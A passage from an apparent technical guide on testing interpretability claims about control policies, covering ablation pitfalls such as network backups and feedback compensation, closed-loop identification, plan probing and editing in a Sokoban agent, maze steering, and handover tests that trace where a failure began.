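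Before choosing between these explanations, the researcher should check how large an effect the experiment could have missed. With 50 pairs of rollouts, if the outcome differs within 18% of the pairs, the 95% confidence interval extends 12 percentage points either side of the measured difference, so a real loss of 10 points could easily be missed. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either side takes about 277 pairs. The researcher should also confirm that the edit changed the activations and could affect the motor command.

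### A decision procedure

Each explanation predicts a different pattern across five tests:

| Explanation | Commands on replayed observations | Path and effort | Chosen start states | Added disturbances | Joint ablation with likely backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | Same | Same | No effect | No effect | No more change than without this component |
| Backup in the network | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Little effect | Little effect | More change than the separate ablations add up to |
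| Correction by the loop | Different | Brief deviation or extra effort | Failures where there is no time to correct | Often slower recovery | About the sum |
| Missing states | Same on ordinary recordings | Same | Failures in states that need the component | Failures if the disturbance produces such a state | No extra change on ordinary recordings |
| Coarse measure | Different | Lasting difference | Failures where the task tolerates less error | Usually normal recovery | About the sum |

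The cheapest tests come first:

1. Compare the path, duration and effort in the rollouts already recorded. A difference that lasts until the end means that the success rate was too coarse. A difference that fades, or a normal path that takes more effort, suggests correction by the loop.
2. Replay recorded observations to both policies and compare their commands. If the commands differ, add disturbances to find out whether the ablation has weakened the policy's corrections.
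3. If the commands are the same, choose start states that should require the component, and compare the policies there.
4. If there is still no difference, ablate the component together with likely backups and replay the recordings again.
5. If none of the tests finds a difference, conclude that the component has no detectable role in the states tested.

Several explanations can hold at once. A backup may replace most of what a component does, for example, while the loop corrects the rest.

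If the ablated policy's commands differ from the intact policy's on replay, a simulator can show whether feedback was compensating for the difference. The researcher saves the ablated policy's commands during replay, then executes them from the same start without computing new ones. If the task fails, the closed-loop rollouts succeeded because of feedback. If it succeeds, the altered commands were harmless even without feedback. As a control, the intact policy's saved commands should reproduce the original rollout.

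### Components without a role

In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. A policy that always chooses "up" scores about 21, compared with more than 33 for an expert policy. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that scored 21.1 with no active neurons in its last two hidden layers, so fixed bias terms alone determined its action.

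Another policy scored 22.0 with four active neurons in the first of these layers, and removing them left the score at 21.9. A third scored 20.8 with five active neurons, but removing those reduced the score to zero. A researcher could not have determined which neurons mattered from the score or the neurons' activity.

### Backup within the network

Ablating a component of a language model often changes the output less than the component's own contribution would suggest, because later parts of the network compensate for the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*. In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* reported it in a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual sentences. When the experimenters ablated one attention layer, which moves information between words, a later attention layer contributed more to the most likely answer, and other late layers that normally lower that answer's score lowered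 it less. In the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, so practice with missing parts cannot explain the effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer:

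self-repair = change in the output score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, a step that rescales the activations to a standard size. Removing a head usually shrinks the activations, so the rescaling amplifies what is left, without any other component having to compensate.

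Joint ablation can expose a backup. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses the prompt "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the small language model GPT-2 completes with "Mary". The lead of "Mary" over "John" is 2.57, and ablating the three heads that mainly supply the name reduces it by only 0.28. Ablating these heads together with eight known backup heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations.

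To find backups that nobody has identified yet, the method measures each head's effect twice:

score = effect of ablating the head when the main heads are missing − its effect when they are present

This score ranked a known backup above another head in 94% of comparisons. The best method that used only the intact network managed 67%, and guessing would give 50%. The paper also proves that a backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in the intact network if it stays inactive until the main component is removed.

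Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on at all. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they varied the main component's signal from its normal value (λ = 1) through no information (λ = 0) to the opposite answer (λ = −1). A later unit's contribution to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own part + γ × λ

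Of 81 units, 68 had a slope γ that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. A unit with a negative slope opposes the main signal even in the intact model, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition. Lines fitted to results at three signal strengths predicted those at two others fairly well, which favours a gradual response over a switch, although other smooth curves would also fit. Ahmad and colleagues selected the units for their clear links to words about truth, so the proportions may not apply to whole networks. Researchers can still check whether ablating a unit improves the output, which often happens if the unit opposes the signal but not if it is an inactive backup ablated alone.

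Disproportionate damage from a joint ablation does not prove that a backup exists. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures that contradict common knowledge. Ablating 21 heads together in Qwen-VL 7B changed some of its answers, and in 85.5% of these cases no single ablation would have changed the answer. But single ablations still reduced the common-knowledge answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Each head contributed to that lead, and the answer changed only when enough of them were ablated.

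A feedback loop can produce the same pattern without any backup. In the tray example, ablating either of two components was harmless and ablating both was catastrophic, although neither compensated for the other. To distinguish the two explanations, the joint ablation should use replayed observations and measure commands. If the tray has tipped by 10 mm, ablating either component changes the command by 3 mm and ablating both changes it by 6 mm, the sum of the separate effects. If the components backed each other up, the separate ablations might change the command by 1 mm each and the joint ablation by 6 mm.

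Most evidence of immediate backup comes from language models. In π0.5's language backbone, deleting single features had little effect, while deleting 16 features at the first layer destroyed performance. We can't tell from success rates alone whether the features back each other up or each contribute part of the performance.

### Sudden and lasting lesions

In animals, a backup may take days to develop. Monkeys have two brain areas that can trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. According to *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018), permanent loss of either area disturbs these movements only briefly, whereas loss of both disturbs them persistently. However, when experimenters temporarily numbed the superior colliculus, electrical stimulation of the frontal eye field failed to produce an eye movement about half of the time. Apparently, one area can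 replace the other only after some reorganisation.

*Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing* (Kawai, Markman et al., 2015) found that rats could still perform a learned sequence of movements after a permanent lesion of the motor cortex. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff et al., 2015) studied five rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 0.7 seconds apart, and found that their performance collapsed when a drug silenced part of the motor cortex. One of these rats later received a permanent lesion and performed normally ten days afterwards.

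Experiments on zebra finches suggested why. A brain area called Nif sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of song. When Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif with a drug, the birds' song resembled the babbling of young birds. After permanent lesions of Nif on both sides of the brain, the birds did not sing for two days, then sang almost normally without having practiced. Recordings after lesions on one side showed that spontaneous activity in HVC dropped at once and recovered over several hours. The sudden loss of input had disrupted HVC, even though HVC did not need information from Nif to produce the song.

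Otchy and colleagues call a circuit *permissive* if a behaviour needs its activity but not its information, and *instructive* if it supplies information the behaviour needs. Sudden silencing can make a permissive area look instructive. A lasting lesion can cause the opposite mistake, because the brain may have reorganised before anyone tests it. This reorganisation can be slow. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023) permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a finch's song circuit (*Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*). The song was badly disturbed for about two months and then recovered, although the neurons remained silent.

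An ordinary ablation resembles sudden silencing, because a trained network's weights do not change during a rollout. Zeroing a component may have an effect only because it removes a nearly constant signal, as with the input marker in π0.5. If zeroing has an effect but mean replacement has none, the component is probably permissive.

Removing part of a policy and then training the policy further resembles a lasting lesion. *Drop-Then-Recovery* (2026) removed half of the blocks in OpenVLA-OFT's language backbone, and the policy reached a success rate of 98.3%, compared with 95.0% for the original. When half of the vision blocks were removed, the success rate was 83.9%, even though those blocks contain far fewer parameters. *Less Fusion, Same Action* (2026) removed many of the connections between the modules of four robot policies. After adaptation, the policies kept 95.8% to 100.6% of their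 original success rates on one benchmark. These results show that a policy can learn to work without the removed parts, but not that the original policy didn't use them.

*Action Shaping* (2026) gave policies an extra output head and measured how removing it changed the return at four points in training. Around the time its output was largest, the head raised the normalised return by up to 0.09 or 0.11, depending on the training algorithm. By the end of training, removing it had no measurable effect because the rest of the policy had absorbed its function. Across 20 tasks, removal still lowered the return by about 0.03 wherever this absorption was incomplete.

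### Disturbances and the controlled variable

A disturbance can reveal that an ablation has weakened the policy's corrections, since the sensitivity function predicts a larger leftover error. The researcher might push the gripper sideways or move the bowl during the reach, at the same step and by the same amount for the intact and ablated policies, then measure the largest deviation and how long it takes to disappear. The disturbance should be small enough that the intact policy usually succeeds.

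The disturbance also has to affect something that the policy controls. William Powers, who founded perceptual control theory, proposed a way to find out what that is. The theory treats behaviour as a means of keeping perceived quantities close to desired values. His *test for the controlled variable* has four steps:

1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Predict how far a disturbance would move this variable if nothing opposed it.
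3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable moves about as far as predicted, reject the guess. If it moves much less, keep it.
4. Find the action that opposes the disturbance, and check that the opposition stops when the system can no longer sense the variable.

Suppose an arm hovers above a bowl, and a researcher wants to know whether the policy controls the gripper's height above the table or above the bowl. The researcher raises the bowl by 4 cm, and the gripper rises by 3.8 cm. If the policy held the height above the table constant, the gripper would have stayed still and ended up 4 cm closer to the bowl. It ended up only 0.2 cm closer, so the policy probably controls the height above the bowl.

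The psychologist Richard Marken turned the test into computer demonstrations. In one, a person's mouse moves several shapes at once, while the program disturbs each shape independently. The person chooses one shape to control, and the program identifies it as the one whose position correlates least with its own disturbance. As in Kennaway's simulation, successful control removes the correlation.

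The fourth step is important for robot arms because many have a fast low-level controller that resists pushes by itself. The researcher can hold the policy's last target fixed and push the arm again. If the arm resists just as strongly, the resistance does not come from the policy.

The researcher applies the same test to the original and ablated policies. If the ablated policy raises the gripper by only 2 cm when the bowl rises by 4 cm, the ablated component helps control the gripper's height above the bowl, even if both policies complete the task. An ablation that only adds a constant offset to the commands may not change the response to disturbances. The researcher can then detect its effect as a lasting shift in the commands.

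### Why undisturbed rollouts can mislead

It may seem easier to estimate from existing rollouts how the arm responds to commands, and then calculate how well the loop would correct an error. Control engineers know this task as *closed-loop identification*, and Forssell and Ljung's *Closed-loop identification revisited* (1999) sets out the main methods in a common framework. The difficulty takes only a few lines of algebra. Let y be the gripper's deviation from its target height, u the command, and d a disturbance that moves the gripper:

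y = P × u + d

u = F × y + v

P is the plant, here the effect of a command on the height. F is the policy's response to a deviation, and v is a signal that the experimenter adds to the command. Kiemel and colleagues use equations of the same form for muscles and body movement. In an ordinary rollout, v is zero. The second equation then gives

y / u = 1 / F

and P has disappeared from the result. A researcher who fits y to u obtains the inverse of the controller instead of the plant.

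For example, let P = 1 and F = −4. A command of 1 cm raises the gripper by 1 cm, but the fit gives −0.25, as though an upward command lowered it. The gripper is low whenever the policy commands it upward, because the low position causes the command. The fit matches the data perfectly, and more rollouts would not change the estimate.

Adding a random signal v to the commands solves the problem if the researcher records it. Since v is independent of d, taking the covariance of the first equation with v gives

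cov(y, v) = P × cov(u, v)

so dividing one covariance by the other yields P. Simply fitting y to u is not enough. If v and d have the same variance, the fit in this example gives −0.18, which still has the wrong sign. In the same way, recorded pushes on the arm reveal F, because cov(u, d) = F × cov(y, d) if v is independent of d.

There is also an indirect method, which Pelckmans (2010) describes in lecture slides. The researcher measures how much v changes y in the closed loop, which is G = P/(1 − PF), and solves for P:

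P = G / (1 + G × F)

Here G is 0.2, so P is 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1. The method requires knowing the controller, which is often a drawback in engineering. It rarely is in interpretability research, because the researcher has the network and can measure F by replay. Direct fitting can also work with the right noise model. *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (Ljung and Forssell, 1999) shows how to choose one that avoids the bias.

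A neural network simulator trained only on rollouts of the intact policy can make the same error. It may reproduce those rollouts well and still predict the wrong response to an ablated policy's commands. If the policy samples its actions, the sampling noise can serve as v, provided it is large enough and the researcher has recorded it.

### States that never arose

Some components may matter only after something has gone wrong. If the intact policy drops the bowl in 1% of rollouts, there is a 61% chance that 50 rollouts contain no drop. Even if ablating a component made recovery from a drop impossible, the success rate would fall by at most one percentage point. Starting every rollout with the bowl lying beside the gripper would reveal the loss within a few dozen rollouts.

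Researchers can choose states for testing the ablation based on the component's supposed function, the recorded moments when it is most active, or the states in which ablated rollouts have failed. The intact policy should be able to succeed from these states, since otherwise the ablated policy's failure there would be little evidence that the component matters.

Animal experiments show how much the choice of task matters. *Sensorimotor Cortex Commands the Performance of Skilled Movement* (Neuroscience News) describes mice that had learned to reach for food. When experimenters inhibited the motor cortex, the mice paused mid-reach, then continued from the same point once the inhibition ended. The inhibition did not interrupt licking or grooming, so an experiment limited to those behaviours would have found no effect. Cowan and colleagues mention that blinded cockroaches follow walls about as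 well as sighted ones, because they feel the wall with their antennae. This result reveals little about how cockroaches use vision where there is no wall to touch.

### Finer measures and later recovery

For a robot arm, informative measures include completion time, path length, the number of repeated grasps and the total size of the commands. For a language-model agent, the researcher can count actions, returns to earlier pages and corrected entries. It is best to choose two or three in advance, because testing many measures, like testing many features, produces false findings.

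An ablation can also appear to do nothing if its effect is measured only after the policy has recovered. Engwegen, Horsch and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control*, trained recurrent controllers that move simulated robots with many different bodies. The memory helps a controller infer properties of the body that its observations do not include. In one experiment, they held the memory at zero for the first 100 steps of each episode. The robots moved poorly during this time but later regained their usual reward per step. Measuring only steps 300 to 500 would have made the memory look unimportant.

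The recovery came after the ablation ended, so it shows that the controllers can rebuild a useful memory after 100 steps of poor movement, not that they can compensate for missing memory. To test for compensation, the experimenters would have to hold the memory at zero for the whole episode. If the reward per step then rose again, the controllers would have to be getting what the memory normally provides from the current observations, perhaps because the robot had reached a position from which it was easier to move.

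## Testing a claimed internal plan in a game-playing agent

If an agent plans ahead, its activations at step one contain information about the move it will make at step twenty. Editing those activations should then make it possible to change that later move in a predictable way. Changing the next action is much weaker evidence, because editing any component close to the output can do that, whether or not the agent plans. Much of the work on this question uses the puzzle game Sokoban.

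### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on a walled 8×8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The right first move may therefore depend on what happens dozens of moves later. The game has no randomness, so if the agent always takes its most probable action, any difference between an edited run and an intact run of the same level is due to the edit.

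The agent in these studies is a *DRC* (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network whose memory has the same layout as the board. The network has three layers, each with 32 numbers per square, and updates them three times before every move. An update combines each square's values with those of its immediate neighbours, so most information spreads across the board one square at a time. The agent is *model-free*, meaning it has no separate part for predicting what an action will do, and nobody programmed it to search. However, it solves more levels if it has to stand still for a few steps first, as you would expect if it used the time to plan.

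### Reading future moves from memory

Bush and colleagues looked for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each takes the value up, down, left, right or never. The correct values depend on the agent's later behaviour, so the experimenters could fill them in only after an episode had ended.

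They trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000. A probe that received only the 32 numbers for one square predicted the agent's future moves far better than a probe that received the board itself. Giving the probe the neighbouring squares too improved its predictions only a little, so each square's memory seems to hold that square's part of the plan.

Together, the predictions for all the squares form a map of arrows, which usually connect boxes to targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the arrows became more accurate with further updates. The experimenters also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor with another box at its end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three waiting steps when it was 14 squares long. This fits a search that works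 backward from the far end of the corridor, but the arrows could still be a by-product that plays no part in choosing moves.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the arrows matter, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one type the agent chooses its own route, and in the other it chooses a route for a box. They drew 25 levels of each type and rotated and mirrored them to get 200. Without edits, the agent takes the short route.

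The edit adds a probe's vector w for the desired value to the memory g of a square:

g′ = g + w

In each edit, the experimenters added the vector for "never" to the squares of the short route at every step until the end of the episode. They also added a direction vector to the first square of the long route, but stopped once the agent had stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar length from untrained probes.

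| Edited layer | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure is an average over five probes. For the agent's route at layer 3, the random probes succeeded in 27.8% of levels on average, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of the five must have succeeded in about 70% or more. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can make the agent avoid it, which leaves only the long route. The success rate for boxes at layer 3 is lower but more convincing, because random vectors hardly ever succeeded there.

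The standard deviations measure variation between probes, not between levels. The 200 levels of each type come from only 25 designs, so a confidence interval for new levels should come from resampling whole designs, just as episodes of the same robot task should be resampled together.

### A new plan or a repeated push

The edits may have produced these success rates by giving the agent a new plan, which it then carried out. Or the "never" vectors may have just blocked the shorter route at every step. In that case, an agent that chose each move afresh, without any stored plan, would also take the longer route.

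Leaving out the "never" vectors helps separate the two explanations. Bush and colleagues found that this lowered success for both types of level, but much more for the agent's route than for the box's, so the agent's route depends heavily on the fence. For the box, the remaining edit ends with the first push, so the agent completes the rest of the long route without help. But that one push may be enough to make the long route the natural continuation. A researcher could check this by forcing the first push without editing the agent's memory and seeing whether the agent still completes the long route.

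The decoded arrows provide further evidence. Four steps into an edited episode, the probes showed the long route instead of the short one. Some of the arrows were on squares that nobody had edited, which suggests that the network had computed the rest of the route. The arrows on edited squares aren't evidence of this, because the experimenters had just added the vectors that the probes detect. Bush and colleagues show examples of arrows on unedited squares but do not count how often they appeared. The examples also come from episodes in which the "never" edits were still running, so they can't show whether the new plan would have lasted without those edits.

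Results from another 200 levels make the fence explanation less likely. In these levels, the obvious first push again blocks a corridor, and the agent solves none of them without extra time. The experimenters edited the square at the corridor's entrance, using the vector for the agent stepping into the corridor, and stopped editing as soon as the box had moved. This edit concerned the agent's path, not the box, yet at layer 2 it often led the agent to push the box out of the way and solve the level. Editing the box's direction worked no better than random vectors at layer 2, but at layer 3 it worked much better than editing the agent's path. If the edits simply biased the agent's next action, that would not explain why editing its path changes what happens to a box.

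The most direct test is a pulse, a single edit at the start. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, tried this in a level where a box can reach its target by a path of 7 squares or one of 13. They wrote both paths into the network's initial memory, each with the last two squares missing. The network completed both paths and chose the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter path two, it chose the shorter one. One edit to memory can therefore determine a route that takes many moves to carry out, although they tested this in only one level and one network.

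### Ablating what memory carries forward

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another DRC agent with the same structure and found that they could read its plan without probes. Each layer has 32 *channels*, and a channel holds one number for every square. In one channel, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box to the right from there. They inspected all 96 channels and identified 59 *path channels*, of which 20 hold box movements, 10 hold the agent's own movements and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 hold the next move, the positions of objects or nothing recognisable.

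Ablating the whole hidden state would not test this classification, because the network also uses that state to calculate its current move. When the experimenters replaced the hidden state with its average at the start of every step, the network solved no levels, but this ablation destroys more than the plan.

They therefore used a *single-step cache ablation*, which removes only what a channel has stored over time:

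1. Take the memory as it was before the previous observation, and set the chosen channels to zero.
2. Run the network on the previous observation, so that these channels receive new values.
3. Use the new values as the memory for the current step.

The recomputed values resemble those the network normally produces. They contain whatever the network can compute from one observation and the unablated channels, but the ablated channels have lost their earlier contents.

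| Ablated channels | Fall in the solve rate, relative to the intact network |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The important comparison is between the last two rows, because both ablations affect the same number of channels. The difference between path channels and the rest may be larger than it appears, since the 22 path channels that remain in the second row can pass parts of the plan back to the ablated ones.

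A channel can be important and still show only a small loss in this test. Eight of the 37 other channels hold the next move, and the agent cannot act properly without those eight. But the network recomputes their contents at every step, so erasing their history has little effect. The loop can also hide part of the damage to the path channels, because the agent sees the new board after each move and can start planning again. That may be enough in levels that need only a short plan.

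A test of single actions gives a very different ranking. At 10,000 moves from ordinary games, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the memory to make the agent choose another action:

| Edited part | Next action changed as intended |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
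| Probe vectors for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe vectors for agent movement | 20.7% |

The channels that hold only the next move score highest, and those that hold the agent's later path score far lower. Someone who judged components by this test alone would pick the ones that contain no plan. The agent-movement channels score low partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the experimenters did not exclude the moves where it was.

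The probe vectors for agent movement score lowest, although similar vectors redirected the agent's route almost every time in the earlier study. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This plausibly explains the low score, but the two results are hard to compare because they come from different networks, and the earlier edits covered a whole route and continued for many steps.

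Researchers can also reverse-engineer a memory by keeping a small part of the network and removing everything else. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* does this with an agent that learns an explicit model of its environment. A subnetwork with as little as 0.16% of the original parameters kept full task performance, and edits based on such subnetworks changed the agent's behaviour as intended in 90% of cases on average. Keeping full performance shows that the subnetwork is sufficient for the task, but testing whether the agent can manage without it requires ablation.

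### How the network builds a path

Knowing which channels hold the plan allowed Taufeeque and colleagues to read from the weights how the network constructs it. They describe four processes:

1. *Starting.* Weights that respond to the board activate path channels next to the boxes, the agent and the targets.
2. *Extending.* Other weights copy this activation to the next square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, until the two pieces meet. Straight extensions are stronger than turns.
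3. *Pruning.* A wall produces negative activation, which travels back along the path and erases it, so that another path can develop.
4. *Choosing.* If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker one.

When two boxes have to cross the same square at different times, the network keeps the later move in separate long-term channels and transfers it to the short-term channels after the first move.

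This mechanism explains the result with the two half-written paths. The shorter path normally wins because its two pieces meet sooner, not because the mechanism compares path lengths. Giving the longer path a head start removes that advantage.

The experimenters also tested individual processes. They blocked pruning by changing the negative activation at a wall to a positive one, and the network then planned a path through the wall. They repeated this edit on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative square. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term channels. The lower figure is unsurprising because the network also uses negative values in the short-term channels to choose between directions.

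Another test used levels much larger than those in training. In these levels, the activation faded before the pieces of a path could meet. The original network solved zigzag levels only up to 15×15. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 raised the limit to 25×25, although larger factors could make the activations chaotic. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because it predicted how to repair a failure that unfolds over a whole episode.

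Four other networks with different random starts developed similar channels and extension weights, and most of them showed the same competition between directions. The description still does not explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why slightly reshaping an obstacle or moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan.

The DRC's grid layout may partly explain why its memory is so tidy. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, as it moved through a grid towards a goal. The experimenters could read information about the state from the activations, but patching in one layer's activations from a run with the agent or goal in a different place did not easily redirect the model. Poor play does not explain this result, because they chose pairs of runs in which the model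 acted optimally in both and no action was optimal in both. The information may be spread over many layers, so that editing one leaves the original information in the others.

### Path probability in a maze

In an earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) scored their edits without sampling rollouts. The network had no memory and guided a mouse through a maze. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

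About halfway through the network, they found 11 of 128 channels whose activations marked the position of the cheese. They replaced these activations with ones from another maze and checked the agent's most likely action at the square where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. That action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's choice mainly through the cheese position they encode.

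Next, they tried to send the mouse to a square of their choice by raising the activation at the corresponding position. To score these edits, they used the *normalised path probability*. If the shortest route to the target has t steps, with states s₀ to s_{t−1} and correct actions a₀ to a_{t−1}, it is

P = [π(a₀ | s₀) × π(a₁ | s₁) × … × π(a_{t−1} | s_{t−1})]^(1/t)

where π is the edited policy. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest route to each square. The experimenter puts the mouse on each square of the route, runs the edited network once and notes the probability of the correct move. The result is free of sampling noise. For an agent with memory, the experimenter would also have to carry the memory along the route, because the same square can lead to different actions depending on what came before.

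Mini and colleagues edited the network's activations in 13×13 mazes without cheese. The average over all target squares was 0.647 when they changed one activation in a single channel, and 0.695 when they changed one in each of the eleven channels. Moving the real cheese to the target square worked better than either edit. They infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese, though the edits may also imitate the real signal poorly.

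The root in the formula makes short and long routes comparable, but it also means P is not the chance of arriving. Suppose the mouse makes the correct move with probability 0.65 at each step of a 20-step route and otherwise stands still. It always arrives, after about 31 steps on average, and P is 0.65. Now suppose it makes 19 of the moves with probability 0.99, but takes the correct turn at one junction with probability 0.01. P rises to 0.79, although the mouse nearly always goes the wrong way at that junction. Also reporting the lowest probability on the route, or running a few dozen rollouts, would reveal the difference.

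Scores also need a baseline, because the unedited mouse already tends to go towards the top right. Mini and colleagues compared the mouse with and without their edits and found that the edits increased the path probability for squares at every distance from the route to the corner. Squares far from that route remained the hardest to reach.

Mazes with several objects would permit a stricter test. From the same start, a researcher could run the agent without an edit, with an edit for one object, with an edit for another, and with a random edit of the same size, and count how often it reaches each object. Repeating the runs with the two objects swapped would show whether an edit directs the agent to an object or to a place. The mazes in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) would suit this test, since each contains a goal with one of 12 combinations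 of colour and shape, and some also contain a second object that earns no reward.

### Different procedures behind the same behaviour

An agent can reach its goal equally well from every start state and still use different internal procedures depending on where it starts. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) look for such differences by asking how each part of a network would respond if some start states became more common. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) had proposed this approach.

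The method uses the *regret* G, the best possible return minus the agent's expected return. The experimenters sample many networks whose weights differ slightly from the trained ones. For a component C and a start state s, the *susceptibility* is

χ = −covariance of (rise in G when only C's weights vary) and (G from start s − average G)

A positive value means making s more common would increase the complexity of C, roughly how tightly good performance constrains its weights. Regret is computed over the whole episode, so the measure includes what happens long after the first action. But the measure describes how the network would respond to a different mix of starts, and does not identify what the network computes during a rollout.

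The test case was again a mouse looking for cheese, this time on an open 11×11 grid. In 40% of the training episodes the cheese was in the top left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. The agents typically learned in three phases. At first they moved up or left at random, then they always headed for the corner, and finally they went to the cheese wherever it was.

At the start of the third phase, the susceptibilities formed two clusters. One contained the starts from which heading for the corner had already led to the cheese, and the other contained the rest. The agents performed about equally well from both. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network had kept a simpler procedure for the old cases and added a more complex one for the new cases.

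They checked this by steering. For each position of mouse and cheese, they computed how the activations would change if the cheese were on the opposite side of the mouse, then added a growing share of this change until the most likely action no longer led to the cheese. In agents trained with the cheese anywhere, one or two directions often had unusually low susceptibilities. Across 79 of these agents, the share needed for such directions was on average 0.076 higher than for the others at the last layer before the output layer, but 0.025 lower at the first layer. The test covers one action at a time, so it doesn't show how far a sustained edit would divert the mouse from the cheese.

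The two measures also disagree in places. Early in the third phase, 80 of 101 agents had one or two directions whose susceptibilities stood out, compared with only 2 of 97 by the end of training. But the directions that had stood out early were still harder to steer away from, by 0.127. The merging of the clusters therefore does not by itself show that the two procedures had become one.

Another experiment removed certain start states from training. In the first phase, a few start states stood out in the susceptibilities although the agent earned no reward from them. In these states, the cheese was next to the top left corner and the mouse was along the edge on the other side of that corner. Removing them from training reduced the share of runs that reached the third phase from 91.4% to 67.0%, while removing their mirror images lowered it only to 89.0%. Susceptibilities can thus identify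 starts that matter for learning, but this is a different claim from saying that a trained agent uses a particular procedure.

A researcher could test the claim about procedures in closed loop by ablating a component and comparing full rollouts from the two clusters of starts. If the network handles the two clusters differently, some ablations should harm one much more than the other, even when the routes to the cheese are equally long. The grid was small enough to compute susceptibilities for every start state. In a larger environment, a researcher would have to sample starts, and each estimate of regret would require rollouts.

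## Tracing a late failure to its origin

If a robot arm drops a bowl at step 170 while its policy is ablated, a recording shows when the task failed but not the last point at which the intact policy could have saved it. In a simulator, a researcher can find that point by undoing the ablation partway through the run.

### The handover test

The researcher replays the failed run up to step t, hands control to the intact policy and records whether it finishes the task. Repeating this with fresh random numbers gives a recovery rate for step t. If the only reward is 1 for success, this rate is the intact policy's value function at the state the failed run had reached. Suppose that a 200-step run gives these results:

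| Handover at step | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate | 90% | 88% | 85% | 35% | 5% |

The rate falls to zero once the task has failed, so the successive drops are 2, 3, 50, 30 and 5 percentage points. More than half of the loss occurs between steps 80 and 120. With 40 continuations per point, the standard error of the 50-point drop is about 9 points, so chance can't plausibly explain it. The decline from 90% to 85% could easily be chance.

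To narrow the interval, the researcher tests step 100 next and keeps the half with the larger drop. About six halvings reduce 40 steps to one. This works well if the bowl slips at a particular moment. If the loss is spread over many steps, each drop soon becomes too small to measure, and the researcher can only narrow the origin to an interval.

The drop marks the point at which the intact policy can no longer recover, which may come long after the first mistake. In the tray example, an ablation that weakens the corrections acts from the first step, but the intact policy can rescue the tray until it has tipped too far. Paired rollouts are better for finding the first difference in behaviour.

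The test also needs a control, because the researcher picked the run for having failed, and the failure may have been partly bad luck. The *altered* policy should also continue from the same states with fresh random numbers. If it succeeds in 30% of continuations from step 80, the handover at that step adds 55 percentage points, not 85. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) measured how large this effect can be in language-model agents that do office work for a simulated online shop. They restarted 62 failed runs, each at a random step with the agent's original action, and let the same agent continue. It succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations.

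### The reverse test

A second test starts from a successful run of the intact policy. The researcher replays it to step t, switches the ablation on and leaves it on until the end. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Ablation starts at step | 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% | 12% | 15% | 78% | 88% |

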